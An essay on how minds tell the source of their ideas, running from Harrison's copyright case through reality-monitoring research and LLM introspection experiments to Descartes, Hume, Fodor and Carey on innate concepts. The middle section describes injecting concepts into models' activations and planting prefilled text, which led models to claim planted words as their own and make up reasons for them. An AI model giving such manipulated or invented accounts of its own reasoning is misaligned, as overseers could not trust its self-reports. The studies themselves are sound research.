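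The best-known legal case concerns George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord". The company that owned "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued him, and Judge Richard Owen ruled in New York in 1976. Both songs use the same short musical phrase four times and then repeat a second phrase, with an extra grace note at the same place in it. Harrison testified that the song had grown out of some chords he was playing while on tour, and Owen did not believe that he had copied on purpose. Owen found that Harrison knew "He's So Fine" and concluded that his subconscious had supplied a tune he did not consciously remember, which was still infringement under copyright law.

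Harrison's sincerity did very little to settle whether he had copied the earlier song. The court relied on the similarity of the songs, including a detail that two composers would be unlikely to come up with independently, and on his opportunity to hear the earlier one. This is the ordinary method for deciding whether one text derives from another. It makes copying probable, but the court inferred that the copying was subconscious from its other two findings, and nobody tested that inference. Brown and Murphy's experiments left no such doubt about the source of an idea, because the experimenters had a list of who had said what.

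### Telling perception from imagination

*Reality monitoring* is the part of source monitoring that distinguishes between what comes from the world and what the mind produces. It also applies to present experience, as when a person sees something faint and wonders whether it is really there. In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes recalls that he used to trust his senses partly because the ideas they gave him were much livelier than any he formed deliberately. Some psychologists now think the brain uses much the same rule, treating livelier experiences as more likely to come from the world.

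On this account, signals from the eyes and signals from imagination add together in the same parts of the visual system, and a person judges something to be real when the total is strong enough:

$$x = p + m + \varepsilon,\qquad \text{judge "real" if } x > c$$

Here $p$ is the strength of the signal from the eyes, $m$ is the strength of the mental image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $c$ is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary mental image of strength 1 will cross the threshold about 2 percent of the time, and a very vivid image of strength 1.75 about 31 percent of the time. A faint real pattern of strength 1.2 will cross it only about 5 percent of the time if the person is not imagining anything. If the person is imagining the same pattern with strength 1, the total averages 2.2, and the person will judge the pattern real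 about 66 percent of the time but cannot tell from the total how much of it came from the eyes.

The rival view is that the brain keeps track of its own intention to imagine and discounts the resulting signals. If so, someone who imagines a pattern while looking for it should be less likely to report a real one, whereas they should be more likely to report it if imagined and real signals add up.

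*Subjective Signal Strength Distinguishes Reality from Imagination* (Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming, 2023) tested whether people judge an experience to be real when its signal is strong enough to cross a threshold. More than 600 people online imagined striped patterns while watching visual noise, and near the end a real pattern faded in for some of them. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them. Consistent with a threshold, participants were more likely to report a real pattern when they were imagining the same one, and those who reported a real pattern also rated their imagery as more vivid.

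The threshold can also explain an older finding that seems to show the opposite. In 1910 Cheves Perky asked people to picture objects, such as a banana, on a screen while she secretly projected faint images of them. Her participants mistook the projections for their own imagination. This error would be expected if the projections were too weak to bring the total up to the threshold.

Dijkstra and colleagues looked for the signal itself in *A Neural Basis for Distinguishing Imagination from Reality* (2025). They scanned 26 people who tried to detect a faint pattern while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, was stronger when people judged the pattern real, including when they had only imagined it. Activity in the anterior insula was associated with the yes-or-no judgment. These findings are correlations,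 and showing that the judgment depends on the signal would require changing the signal and seeing whether the judgment changed with it, which is hard to do in a person.

### Changing what a language model "intended"

It is fairly easy to test whether a language model can tell where its ideas came from. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its layers turn each token into long lists of numbers called *activations*. An experimenter can record these numbers, alter them, and then examine the model's reports about itself.

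Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models, in work he first published in October 2025. To find a pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded the activations when the model was about to answer a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. He then added the difference to the activations in a new conversation:

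$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a_{\text{bread}}-\bar a)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation at some layer, $a_{\text{bread}}$ is the activation recorded for bread, $\bar a$ is the average, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

Lindsey's experiment on planted words comes closest to the question in Harrison's case. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind. Lindsey overwrote its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually answered that the word was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

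Lindsey ran this with 50 sentence-word pairs and added several controls. Injecting a different concept did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone was not enough. Injecting the right concept after the planted word did not work either. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not simply replaced what it was reading. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one.

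The model could in principle have judged the planted word by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. The experiment is evidence that it also uses a stored trace of what it was about to say. Its self-report therefore depends on an internal state, but is easy to manipulate, since a planted intention led the model to claim the planted word as its own.

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and then named the concept on about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models reported one. A positive report is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection. Even if the true false-alarm rate is 3 percent, which 100 clean trials cannot rule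 out, a report that sounds correct makes an injection about 87 percent likely. Without such a report, the chance is still about 45 percent.

Some of the failures resemble cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a memory for a new idea. After an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had influenced its answer even though the model did not report it.

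Lindsey also tested models on a counterpart to reality monitoring. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. In some trials he asked it to repeat the sentence, and in others to name the word it was thinking about. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, so they did not generally mistake the injected concept for part of the text.

### Replications and doubts

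Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test for injected thoughts with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9 percent of coherent trials, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Its wrong answer was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. If Qwen could tell even roughly what had been injected, its wrong answers should have been related to the right one.

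Other results also separate noticing an injection from naming the injected concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model noticed it about as often but mentioned the concept much less. They concluded that the model detects that something is odd but finds the concept by other means, mainly through the continuing injection, which pushes it to talk about the concept.

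*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is a famous account of human introspection. It describes a study in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position. They knew what they had chosen, but explained the choice with whatever reason seemed plausible.

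Even Qwen's reports of noticing an injection are open to doubt. With an injection at one of its better layers, Qwen also said on 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think there is something to explain, because at such layers Qwen reported genuine injections more often than it said yes to these absurd questions. But a tendency to agree may account for a good part of any single "yes".

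Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, make a stronger case that content survives. They injected a concept into the first part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model, removed the injection, and then asked about it. Given a list of nine concepts, the model could pick out several of them, though never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald answer that information can persist in a model and affect its choices without the model recognising it as the content of an injected thought. Harrison's tune would be a human example, if the judge was right. The dispute is about whether choosing the right item from a list counts as introspection or priming, and a better score on the list would not resolve it.

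A model's reports also depend heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3 percent after an injection. The probability rose to 39.9 percent when they first showed the model a document explaining how such introspection might work, while false alarms rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. But the same document reduced the accuracy of one version of Llama from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

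Training has a similar influence. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that after its first training on text, the model Gemma3-27B could not tell injections from controls and claimed an injection in about 40 percent of both. In another model, which had checkpoints from each stage, the ability appeared after developers trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. The team also found features in Gemma that push it towards "no" by default, and others that respond to an injection and suppress the first group. When they removed the part of the finished model's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. The default "no" works rather like the threshold in reality monitoring, and training appears to have set it high.

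The planted-word result has held up better than the reports of injected thoughts. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B with pairs of requests such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". After the first request they sometimes planted the opening words "Haggis is", and the model usually reported correctly that someone else had begun its answer. They then replaced the stored results of reading the first request with those from reading the second, so that the model's record of its intention matched haggis. The probability of a "planted" verdict fell below 1 percent in four of five subject areas and to 16 percent in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had answered freely and they swapped in a mismatched intention, it disowned its answer in all eight areas tested, for at least one timing of the swap in each.

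The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. So the model seems to compare its words with a stored intention when asked, rather than label them as its own while producing them. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay proposed a very similar process for people. The model also predicts the next word more confidently when reading its own text than when reading another model's, but this implicit recognition uses a different mechanism, and the stated verdict does not depend on it.

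These experiments use artificial interventions and short requests. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came nearer to normal use in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, where they wrote passages into a model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had produced them. When the passages went against its usual preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35 percent of them as not its own, depending on where they were inserted. It never disowned an unaltered passage. With more explicit prompting, it caught 95 percent of the passages planted in its reasoning. It was more likely to disown a passage if the style was unfamiliar. An unfamiliar opinion mainly made it return to its usual answer, often without reporting that the passage was foreign.

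In longer records of programming work, the judgments relied on much weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were more likely to identify work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 classified almost everything as not its own, including most of the successful work it had produced. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software left in the text, and removing them changed its answers substantially. Success and formatting may correlate with authorship, as sensory detail does with perception, but anyone who knows which cues a model uses can plant them.

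### When there is no record to check against

The experimenters behind every error rate here knew the right answer because they had kept the list of words, controlled the screen or made the injection. With such a record, we can measure how reliable a kind of report is, then cautiously rely on it in similar cases where there is no record. The measurements do not transfer very far, since Opus 4.5 did much better on planted programming work than on planted chat, and GPT-5.2 did the opposite.

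These experiments also concern the recent source of a word or an image, whereas Descartes asked how he came to have an idea at all. When Opus 4.1 disowns "bread", it is judging whether it meant to use the word. It had the concept of bread before the conversation began, and none of the experiments asked it whether that concept was absorbed from its training data or composed from simpler parts. Lindsey notes that a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned to say so in training, without examining anything in itself. Its account of how it acquired the concept of bread could be correct in the same way.

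People cannot tell from memory whether most of what they know is innate or learned. An innate idea would come with no memory of learning it, so we would seem to have had it for as far back as we can remember. But hardly anyone remembers learning the word "bread" either, though everyone who knows it did learn it.

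## Taking an idea apart to see whether it was constructed

A person who cannot remember where an idea came from can still examine it. If somebody built it from other ideas, it should separate into those ideas, as the idea of a winged horse separates into a horse and wings. Descartes tried this on his own ideas, and David Hume later looked for the experience behind each part. Psychologists have since worked in the other direction, trying to build an idea from parts that a child might have.

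### Descartes's triangle

Descartes left the origin of his ideas open in the Third Meditation. Nolan (1997), in *The Ontological Status of Cartesian Natures*, argues that Descartes returns to the question in the Fifth because he thinks he can now answer it. His main example is the triangle. He can choose whether to think of a triangle, which might suggest that he made it up, but once he thinks of one, he can prove that its angles add up to two right angles and that its longest side is opposite its largest angle. He concludes that he cannot have invented these properties, because he recognises them "whether I want to or not" (in the translation in LibreTexts' *Meditations 5 and 6*), even if he gave them no thought when he first imagined a triangle.

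In his June 1641 letter to Mersenne, quoted in *True and Immutable Natures* (Doney 1997), Descartes contrasts what he puts into an idea with what he draws out of it. If he constructs an idea and then infers something he explicitly put there, he has learned nothing. But from an innate idea he can draw out something he had not noticed was in it, such as the sum of a triangle's angles.

Descartes had seen triangular objects, so his idea of a triangle might have come through his eyes. He answers that he can prove just as much about countless shapes he has never encountered. A figure with a thousand sides, which he discusses in the Sixth Meditation, is too complicated to picture, but the angles of any figure with $n$ sides add up to $(n-2)\times180$ degrees, so its angles add up to 179,640 degrees. This is good evidence that he did not copy every shape from an object. It is much weaker evidence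 against Gassendi, who could say that Descartes built the figure from sides and angles he had seen. Descartes's only reply to that is his claim that a constructed idea cannot surprise the person who constructed it.

Descartes says that an idea of this kind has a "true and immutable nature", and scholars disagree about what such a nature is. Anthony Kenny takes the nature of the triangle to be something eternal that God created outside any human mind, whereas Nolan takes it to be an innate idea, considered in terms of its content. If Kenny is right, the triangle would constrain anyone who thought about it, however they had acquired the idea, so the constraint would not be evidence that the idea is innate.

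### Splitting ideas

Descartes argued that existence belongs to the idea of God just as the sum of its angles belongs to the idea of a triangle. In *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), by Caterus, Mersenne and Descartes, the Dutch theologian Johannes Caterus replied that the idea of an *existing lion* also includes existence, since it would be a different idea without it, but this doesn't mean that any lion has to exist.

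Descartes answered with a test for whether the intellect has assembled an idea. The intellect can split any idea it has assembled, "not by mere abstraction, but through a clear and distinct intellectual operation". If it can't split an idea in this way, it did not assemble it.

Abstraction here means leaving a property out of one's thoughts, as when someone thinks about a triangle without thinking about the sum of its angles. Splitting is harder because it requires denying that the thing has the property while understanding what one denies. Descartes can think of a horse without wings and a lion that does not exist, so he can split the ideas of a winged horse and an existing lion. He cannot understand a triangle whose angles do not add up to two right angles, so he cannot split that property from the idea of a triangle.

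As Descartes states the test, every assembled idea can be split. This would show that an idea nobody can split was not assembled, but it would not show that every idea that can be split was assembled. Descartes nevertheless seems to infer this too, because he concludes that a winged horse has no true nature from how easily its wings can be removed in thought.

He then has difficulty with a triangle inscribed in a square. At first he lists it with the winged horse and the existing lion, since it is easy to think of a triangle without a square around it. A few lines later he says that the combined figure has a nature as true and unchangeable as the triangle's or the square's, if one considers the properties that arise from combining them. His example is that the square has at least twice the area of the triangle. Suppose the square has sides of length $s$, and the triangle has one of those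 sides as its base and its third corner on the opposite side. Its area is $\tfrac12 s\times s$, half the area of the square, and no triangle inside the square can have a larger area. This property belongs to neither figure alone, and someone can draw one inside the other without intending it or knowing about it.

Doney suggests that Descartes might have avoided the difficulty by separating the whole idea from its parts. Frans Burman, a student who questioned Descartes in 1648, pointed out that one can demonstrate properties even of a chimera, the monster made of several animals. Descartes replied that everything we conceive clearly and distinctly in a chimera is a true entity. On Doney's suggestion, the parts of the chimera may have true natures although somebody made up the whole. The same distinction would cover the astronomers' idea of the sun, which Descartes called constructed although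 much of it is presumably clear and distinct. It does not help with the triangle in the square, where Descartes grants a true nature to the whole.

A person can construct an idea and still find that it has a true and immutable nature. Such a nature may show that the idea's consequences don't depend on anyone's wishes, but it doesn't show that nobody constructed the idea.

Failing to split an idea is not conclusive either. Descartes's idea of a triangle had a removable part that he had not noticed, the assumption that the surface is flat. Nineteenth-century mathematicians learned to drop that assumption, and could then deny his theorem that the angles add up to 180 degrees without contradicting themselves. On a globe, for example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, has three right angles, which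 add up to 270 degrees.

### Inventions that surprise their inventors

In her book *Descartes* (1978), Margaret Wilson attacked the Fifth Meditation's test with an idea she made up, the "Onk", defined as the first extraterrestrial form of life that humans discover. Although she invented the idea, it has consequences that she might not have foreseen and must accept. An Onk must be able to take in food and reproduce, because it is a form of life.

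She returned to the example in an article in Portuguese, *Naturezas verdadeiras e imutáveis* (1997), and softened her criticism. She now thought she had relied too heavily on a translation in which Descartes recognises the properties *although* he had not thought of them before. "Even if" is closer to the Latin, and it suggests that the consequences need only be independent of his will, whether or not he foresaw them. Onk is still a counterexample on this reading, since nobody can choose whether a form of life takes in food. The splitting test easily rules out Onk, but Wilson had objected in 1978 that it also rules out the triangle, because we can separate the notion of an angle from the notion of three.

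The best reply comes from Doney, who was developing a suggestion by Walter Edelberg. Doney says that if an idea is easy to split, that is a reason to think somebody invented it, but the reason is defeated if the whole has consequences that we cannot attribute to any one component. The triangle in the square has such a consequence, the ratio of the areas. Onk's eating and reproducing follow from "form of life" alone, so Onk still counts as an invention. Wilson found Doney's view more plausible than Edelberg's own reading, on which splitting an idea shows only that we have no reason *yet* to think it has a true nature. She still doubted that Descartes's texts were fully consistent.

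Doney's amendment deals with Onk, but not with every invention. People invented the rules of chess, and those rules imply that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king. This does not follow from the rule for the knight or the rule for the king alone, and presumably nobody intended it. By Doney's standard chess has a true nature, and perhaps it should, but we know that people constructed it.

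### Hume's question

Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) begins the search for an idea's source by taking the idea apart. He divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which are sensations and feelings as we have them, and ideas, the fainter copies we use in thinking. According to his *copy principle*, every simple idea first comes from a simple impression that it resembles. A complex idea need not resemble any impression, because the mind can rearrange simple ideas. Someone who has seen gold and a mountain can think of a golden mountain.

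To trace an idea, one divides it into simple ideas and looks for the impression that each copies. Hume recommends this in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) for any philosophical term that seems suspicious, asking "from what impression is that supposed idea derived?" If there is none, the term probably does not stand for any idea.

Hume looked for the impression behind the idea of necessary connection, the idea that a cause *makes* its effect happen. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first ball move and then the second, but nothing we see shows that the second had to move. Watching a hundred collisions shows us nothing new in any one of them, but we come to expect the second motion as soon as we see the first. Hume concluded that this felt expectation is the impression behind the idea, so the idea comes from a habit of the observer, even though it seems to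 come from the balls.

Hume's verdicts are only as reliable as the principle behind them. He supports it by challenging his readers to find a simple idea with no matching impression, and by observing that people who lack an experience also lack the idea. Someone who has never tasted a pineapple, he says, has no proper idea of its taste. Antony Flew objected that Hume presents the principle as a generalisation from experience, but then uses it to dismiss any idea that would be a counterexample. If a nativist claims that an idea with no matching impression is innate, Hume will reply that it is not an idea at all. Don Garrett argues in Hume's defence, in *Cognition and Commitment in Hume's Philosophy* (1997), that a well-supported generalisation can reasonably make us suspicious of an apparent exception, and that Hume examines such cases before he gives his verdict. This seems fair to Hume's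 practice, but the test then does little to persuade anyone who doubts the generalisation.

Hume himself gave a counterexample to his principle that simple ideas come from matching impressions. A man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. He looks at all the other shades of blue, arranged from darkest to lightest, and notices a larger step where the missing one belongs. Hume thinks the man could form the idea of that shade from his own imagination, and admits that simple ideas therefore do not always come from matching impressions. But he says the case is too unusual to be a reason for changing the principle.

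The missing shade of blue is a less unusual case than Hume suggests. A musician could probably imagine a missing note between two she has heard, and the same may be true of any quality that varies by degrees. In a note added to the *Treatise*, Hume says that blue and green resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do, although all three are simple. Ideas with no parts can therefore have positions relative to one another, and the mind can use these positions to fill a gap. Most of Hume's view is unaffected, because the man needs the neighbouring shades, and somebody who had seen only grey could never get the idea of blue by filling gaps. But if the man forms the idea of the missing shade, he has constructed a simple idea. This affects the tracing procedure, because an idea that cannot be taken apart may still have been made by its owner.

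### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a primitive concept

A *primitive* is a representation that is not made of other representations. Hume thought that we get our primitives by copying impressions. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and again in 1981 that we cannot learn primitives.

He had in mind the usual laboratory experiment on learning concepts. An experimenter shows somebody a series of cards and says which of them are "miv". The person guesses that miv cards are the red ones, finds a red card that is not miv, and tries again. Eventually she guesses that a card is miv if it is red and square, and every further card agrees. Fodor thought that this was the only account of concept learning anyone had, and drew out its consequences:

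1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about which things fall under it, and to confirm the hypothesis.
2. Nobody can form a hypothesis without already having the concepts in it.
3. The correct hypothesis says that something falls under the new concept if and only if it meets a certain condition, and the condition has to have the same content as the concept.
4. If the concept is complex, the learner can state the condition using its parts, as with "red and square".
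5. If the concept is primitive, it has no parts, so the only way to state the condition is to use the concept itself.
6. So a learner must already have a primitive concept in order to learn it, and therefore does not learn it.

Philosophers have looked for definitions of ordinary words for more than two thousand years and have found very few that work. From this, Fodor inferred that most of the concepts we express by single words have no parts. If so, nobody learns the concept of a carburettor. Experience may *trigger* the concept, which is different from learning it. In *LOT 2* (2008) he denied that people learn even complex concepts, arguing that the person in the experiment must be able to think of a card as red and square before she can test whether such cards are miv.

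One reply is that a concept can have parts even if it has no definition. The concept of a bird might consist of typical features, such as feathers, a beak and the ability to fly, none of which a bird strictly has to have. Fodor answered that concepts of this kind do not combine in the way thought requires. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which cannot be predicted from the typical features of pets and of fish.

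Eric Margolis rejects the first premise in *How to Acquire a Concept* (1998). He starts from Fodor's own view that a concept gets its content from a reliable connection to things in the world. A child who sees some zebras remembers what they look like. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share something hidden that makes them that kind. Together, the memory and the assumption are enough to make a new mental symbol respond to zebras, but not to a horse she knows has been painted to look like one. She has learned things about zebras without ever testing a hypothesis of the form "something is a zebra if and only if ...". This seems to be a real way of learning a primitive concept. It depends on a general assumption about animals that may be innate, but that is far less than an innate concept of a zebra.

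In *Concepts* (1998), Fodor also raised a difficulty for his own position. If experience merely triggers the concept of a doorknob, almost any experience might trigger it, even a blow to the head. But people get the concept from doorknobs, as we would expect if they had learned it. Fodor's solution was that being a doorknob is simply a matter of striking minds like ours in a certain way after we have met typical doorknobs. On this view, the tendency to react to such experiences has to be innate, but the concept itself does not.

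### How children come to understand counting

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey accepts that learners sometimes acquire concepts they could not have expressed before, and in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she tries to explain how. Her best-developed example is the concepts of exact whole numbers. It starts from a task Karen Wynn used in the early 1990s, in which an experimenter asks a child for one toy from a pile, then for two, three and so on.

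Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten, but when an experimenter asks them for a particular number of toys, they hand over a random handful. Around the age of two and a half, children start to give exactly one toy for "one" and more than one for every other number. Psychologists call them "one-knowers". Some months later they become "two-knowers", who reliably give two but still give a handful for "three" or "five", and then "three-knowers". Some children also go through a "four-knower" stage. Then, usually between three and a half and four, they start to count the toys out and stop at the right word for any number they can count to. They have grasped the *cardinal principle*, which is that the last word of a count tells how many things there are.

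Carey thinks that no representation a baby starts with could express "exactly seven". Babies can keep track of about three objects at once, with a separate mental record for each. They can also estimate larger quantities, but only roughly, so that eight and sixteen look different to them and eight and nine do not. She calls the process that takes children further *bootstrapping*:

1. The child learns "one, two, three, four ..." as a sequence of sounds in a fixed order, with no more meaning than a nursery rhyme.
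2. She connects "one" with a stored model of a single object, probably with help from the difference between singular and plural nouns. Later she connects "two" with a model of a pair and "three" with a model of a trio.
3. She notices that when she counts two things she stops at "two", and that when she counts three she stops at "three".
4. She notices that each step along the list, from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three", goes with the addition of one object.
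5. She concludes that this holds for the whole list, so the next word always stands for a collection with one more thing in it.

In the first step, the number words are placeholders. The child has the symbols in the right relation to each other before she knows what most of them mean. Carey's answer to Fodor is that the structure for the new concept is in place before the child could state any hypothesis containing that concept.

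Children may reach the fifth step later than Carey supposed. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner (2012) tested children who could already count out toys correctly. They told each child how many things were in a box, added one more, and asked how many there were now. Many children could not say, even for numbers well within their counting range. They had apparently learned a procedure for answering requests without seeing that every number is followed by another that is larger by one. If so, grasping the cardinal principle is a smaller achievement than Carey's induction, and the process her steps describe continues for some years after children grasp that principle.

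Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield object to the induction itself in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006). Everything a three-knower has noticed about small collections is also true of a system in which the numbers run in a loop, like the hours on a clock. The words might start again after "ten", for example, so that "one" applied to both one thing and eleven things. If the child never considers such a system, something already leads her towards the ordinary numbers, and the bootstrapping account presupposes much of what it was meant to explain.

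Margolis and Laurence replied in 2008 that every induction has this problem. Someone who has seen only green emeralds has the same evidence for "all emeralds are green" as for "all emeralds are green until next year and blue afterwards", yet nobody infers that people cannot learn the colour of emeralds. Margolis and Laurence are right that the objection is not specific to numbers, but it does show that an account of how the child learns has to include the inductive bias that makes her prefer one generalisation to another.

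### A concept as a short program

Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built such a bias into a computer model in *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought* (2012). They represent a child's understanding of number words as a small program that takes a collection of objects and returns a word. The learner builds its programs from a fixed set of primitive operations. Some test whether a collection has exactly one, two or three members. Others remove an object, find the next word in the counting list, or allow a program to call itself.

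A one-knower's program returns "one" for a single object and otherwise gives no answer. A two-knower's has an extra clause for pairs. The program for a child who has grasped the cardinal principle is different in kind:

$$L(S)=\begin{cases}\text{“one”} & \text{if } S \text{ has one member}\\[2pt] \text{next}\big(L(S-\{x\})\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the collection and $x$ is any object in it. Given three cups, the program removes one and calls itself on the remaining two, then removes another and calls itself on the last cup, for which it returns "one". It then moves one word along the list for each cup removed, giving "two" and then "three". The same two lines work for any number on the list.

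The learner hears number words together with collections and compares programs by Bayes's rule:

$$P(L\mid D)\;\propto\;P(L)\prod_i P(w_i\mid S_i,L)$$

$P(L)$ is the plausibility of program $L$ before any evidence. It is higher for shorter programs and lower for programs that call themselves. The product measures how well the program predicts each word $w_i$ that the learner hears for a collection $S_i$.

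A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why this learner would improve in stages and then jump. Suppose there are ten number words, and a program gives the word the learner hears a probability of 0.775 if it has the right answer and 0.1 if it has no answer. Each example that only one of two programs can answer then favours that program by a factor of 7.75. Suppose also that the learner initially considers the self-calling program ten billion times less plausible than the three-knower's program. Twelve examples of collections with four or more members are enough to outweigh that. Parents say "one", "two" and "three" far more often than the larger numbers, so the learner adds separate clauses for those words long before it has heard the twelve examples. In the published simulations, the model did become a one-knower, a two-knower and a three-knower, and then mastered the whole list at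 once.

The model can also form programs for looped numbers, but it selects a shorter program instead. This directly answers Rips and his colleagues, although the answer depends on the choice of primitives. If the counting list ran in a loop, as the days of the week do, the same short program would produce looped numbers.

*Can Statistical Learning Bootstrap the Integers?* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2013) makes further criticisms of the model. The modellers chose its fifteen primitives in advance, including ready-made tests for one, two and three. Its evidence stopped at ten, which left open whether the numbers end there. It also does not bootstrap in Carey's sense, because it only recombines what it starts with and checks the results against evidence, which is what Fodor said all learning must be. In 2023, Piantadosi published an extended version that learns a counting procedure and is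 meant to answer several of these criticisms.

Fodor could fairly say that the learner was able to express the number program from the beginning. But in that sense it could also express an enormous number of other programs, nearly all of which it will never form. Locke's objection to calling a bare capacity innate applies here too. The learner constructs the program, though it does so entirely from unlearned primitives.

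### Possible and actual construction

Descartes described to Caterus a man who has the idea of a very intricate machine. Something must explain the intricacy, and Descartes offers three explanations: the man may have seen such a machine, know a great deal of mechanics, or be clever enough to have invented it without any previous knowledge. An engineer could divide the idea into the same wheels and levers in all three cases, so the list of parts would show how somebody might have constructed the idea, but not whether this man did.

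A person could form the idea of Hume's missing shade from the neighbouring shades, but nearly everyone who has the idea has seen the colour, so the fact that it can be constructed doesn't show that it was. Number ideas can also be constructed in more than one way. The 2012 model takes objects away until one is left, whereas a child points to them in turn and counts upwards. Both methods give the right word for every collection, so we can't tell from the child's right answers which one she uses.

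If a mind could have constructed an idea from materials it already had, simplicity gives some reason to think that it did, but what we know about other animals weakens that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) traces the appeal to simplicity to Locke, who thought that an account using only experience and general powers of learning should win if it explained as much as its rival. The entry replies that a simple hypothesis must also fit well with what we know from other sciences. Evolution has prepared other animals for the tasks they face, and birds do not have to learn from experience to eat worms and build with twigs. It would be strange if human beings alone had to start from nothing. This does not show that any particular idea is innate.

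Better evidence comes from the order in which abilities develop. If a child constructs a concept from certain parts, she must have those parts first, and while she has only some of them, she should make the mistakes we would expect. Wynn's children did roughly this when they gave two toys for "two" and a handful for "five". Order alone is not enough, because one ability can develop before another without being part of it, as crawling usually does before walking. It also helps to know whether more of the right experience speeds up the process. Susan Levine and colleagues (2010) recorded 44 families at home while the children were between 14 and 30 months old. The more the parents talked about numbers, the better the children understood number words at nearly four, even after the researchers allowed for family background and how much the parents talked in general. However, the study did not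 control what the parents said, and children who were already interested in numbers may have prompted more of this talk.

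## Arguing that experience could not have supplied an idea

Children who hear more talk about numbers tend to understand number words sooner, as we would expect if experience helps to build the idea. Nativists have looked for ideas of the opposite kind, with more content than experience could provide or a mind could construct from it. Descartes thought that the idea of God was one. Leibniz made a similar case about the truths of mathematics, and Noam Chomsky about grammar. Their arguments have a common form:

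1. A person has a representation with a certain content.
2. The person's experience did not contain enough to supply that content.
3. The person could not have constructed it from what experience did supply.
4. Every representation is innate, acquired or constructed.
5. So this one is innate.

This kind of argument works by ruling out the alternatives to innateness, so nobody has to find the idea in a newborn or explain how it develops. But the list of alternatives must be complete. A doctor who has ruled out every infection she knows of has not shown that an illness is hereditary, because the cause may be an infection nobody has described. "Acquired" and "constructed" each cover many processes, so ruling them out means ruling out even ways of learning that nobody has thought of yet.

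### The idea of God

Descartes's argument in the Third Meditation depends on a distinction between two kinds of reality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing has *formal reality* because it actually exists, and an idea has *objective reality* because it represents something. ("Objective" here means almost the opposite of what it means today.) The idea of Pegasus has formal reality whenever somebody thinks of Pegasus, although Pegasus himself has none.

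Both kinds of reality come in three levels. God, an infinite substance, has the most reality. Finite substances, such as a stone or a mind, have less because they depend on God. Modes are ways for a substance to be, such as a stone's being round, and they have the least because they depend on that substance. Every idea is a mode of somebody's mind, so all ideas have the lowest level of formal reality. They differ in objective reality, which matches the level of whatever they represent.

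Descartes adds a causal principle, that a complete cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Otherwise part of the effect would have come from nothing. He applies this to the content of ideas as well as to their existence:

$$\text{formal reality of the cause}\;\geq\;\text{objective reality of the idea}$$

One idea may come from another, but he thinks the series has to end in something that is not an idea and that really has what the idea represents.

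If we number the levels 1 for a mode, 2 for a finite substance and 3 for an infinite one, Descartes himself is at level 2, so he could cause any idea whose objective reality is 1 or 2. He can take the idea of substance from himself, since he is one, and the ideas of duration and number from remembering and counting his own thoughts. The ideas of shape and motion are harder to explain, because he considers himself a mind that has neither. He answers that they are only modes, so a substance such as himself may contain them "in some higher form". The ideas of heat and cold represent so little reality that he could easily have produced them. But the idea of God has an objective reality of 3, so he concludes that only an infinite being could have caused it, and therefore that God exists.

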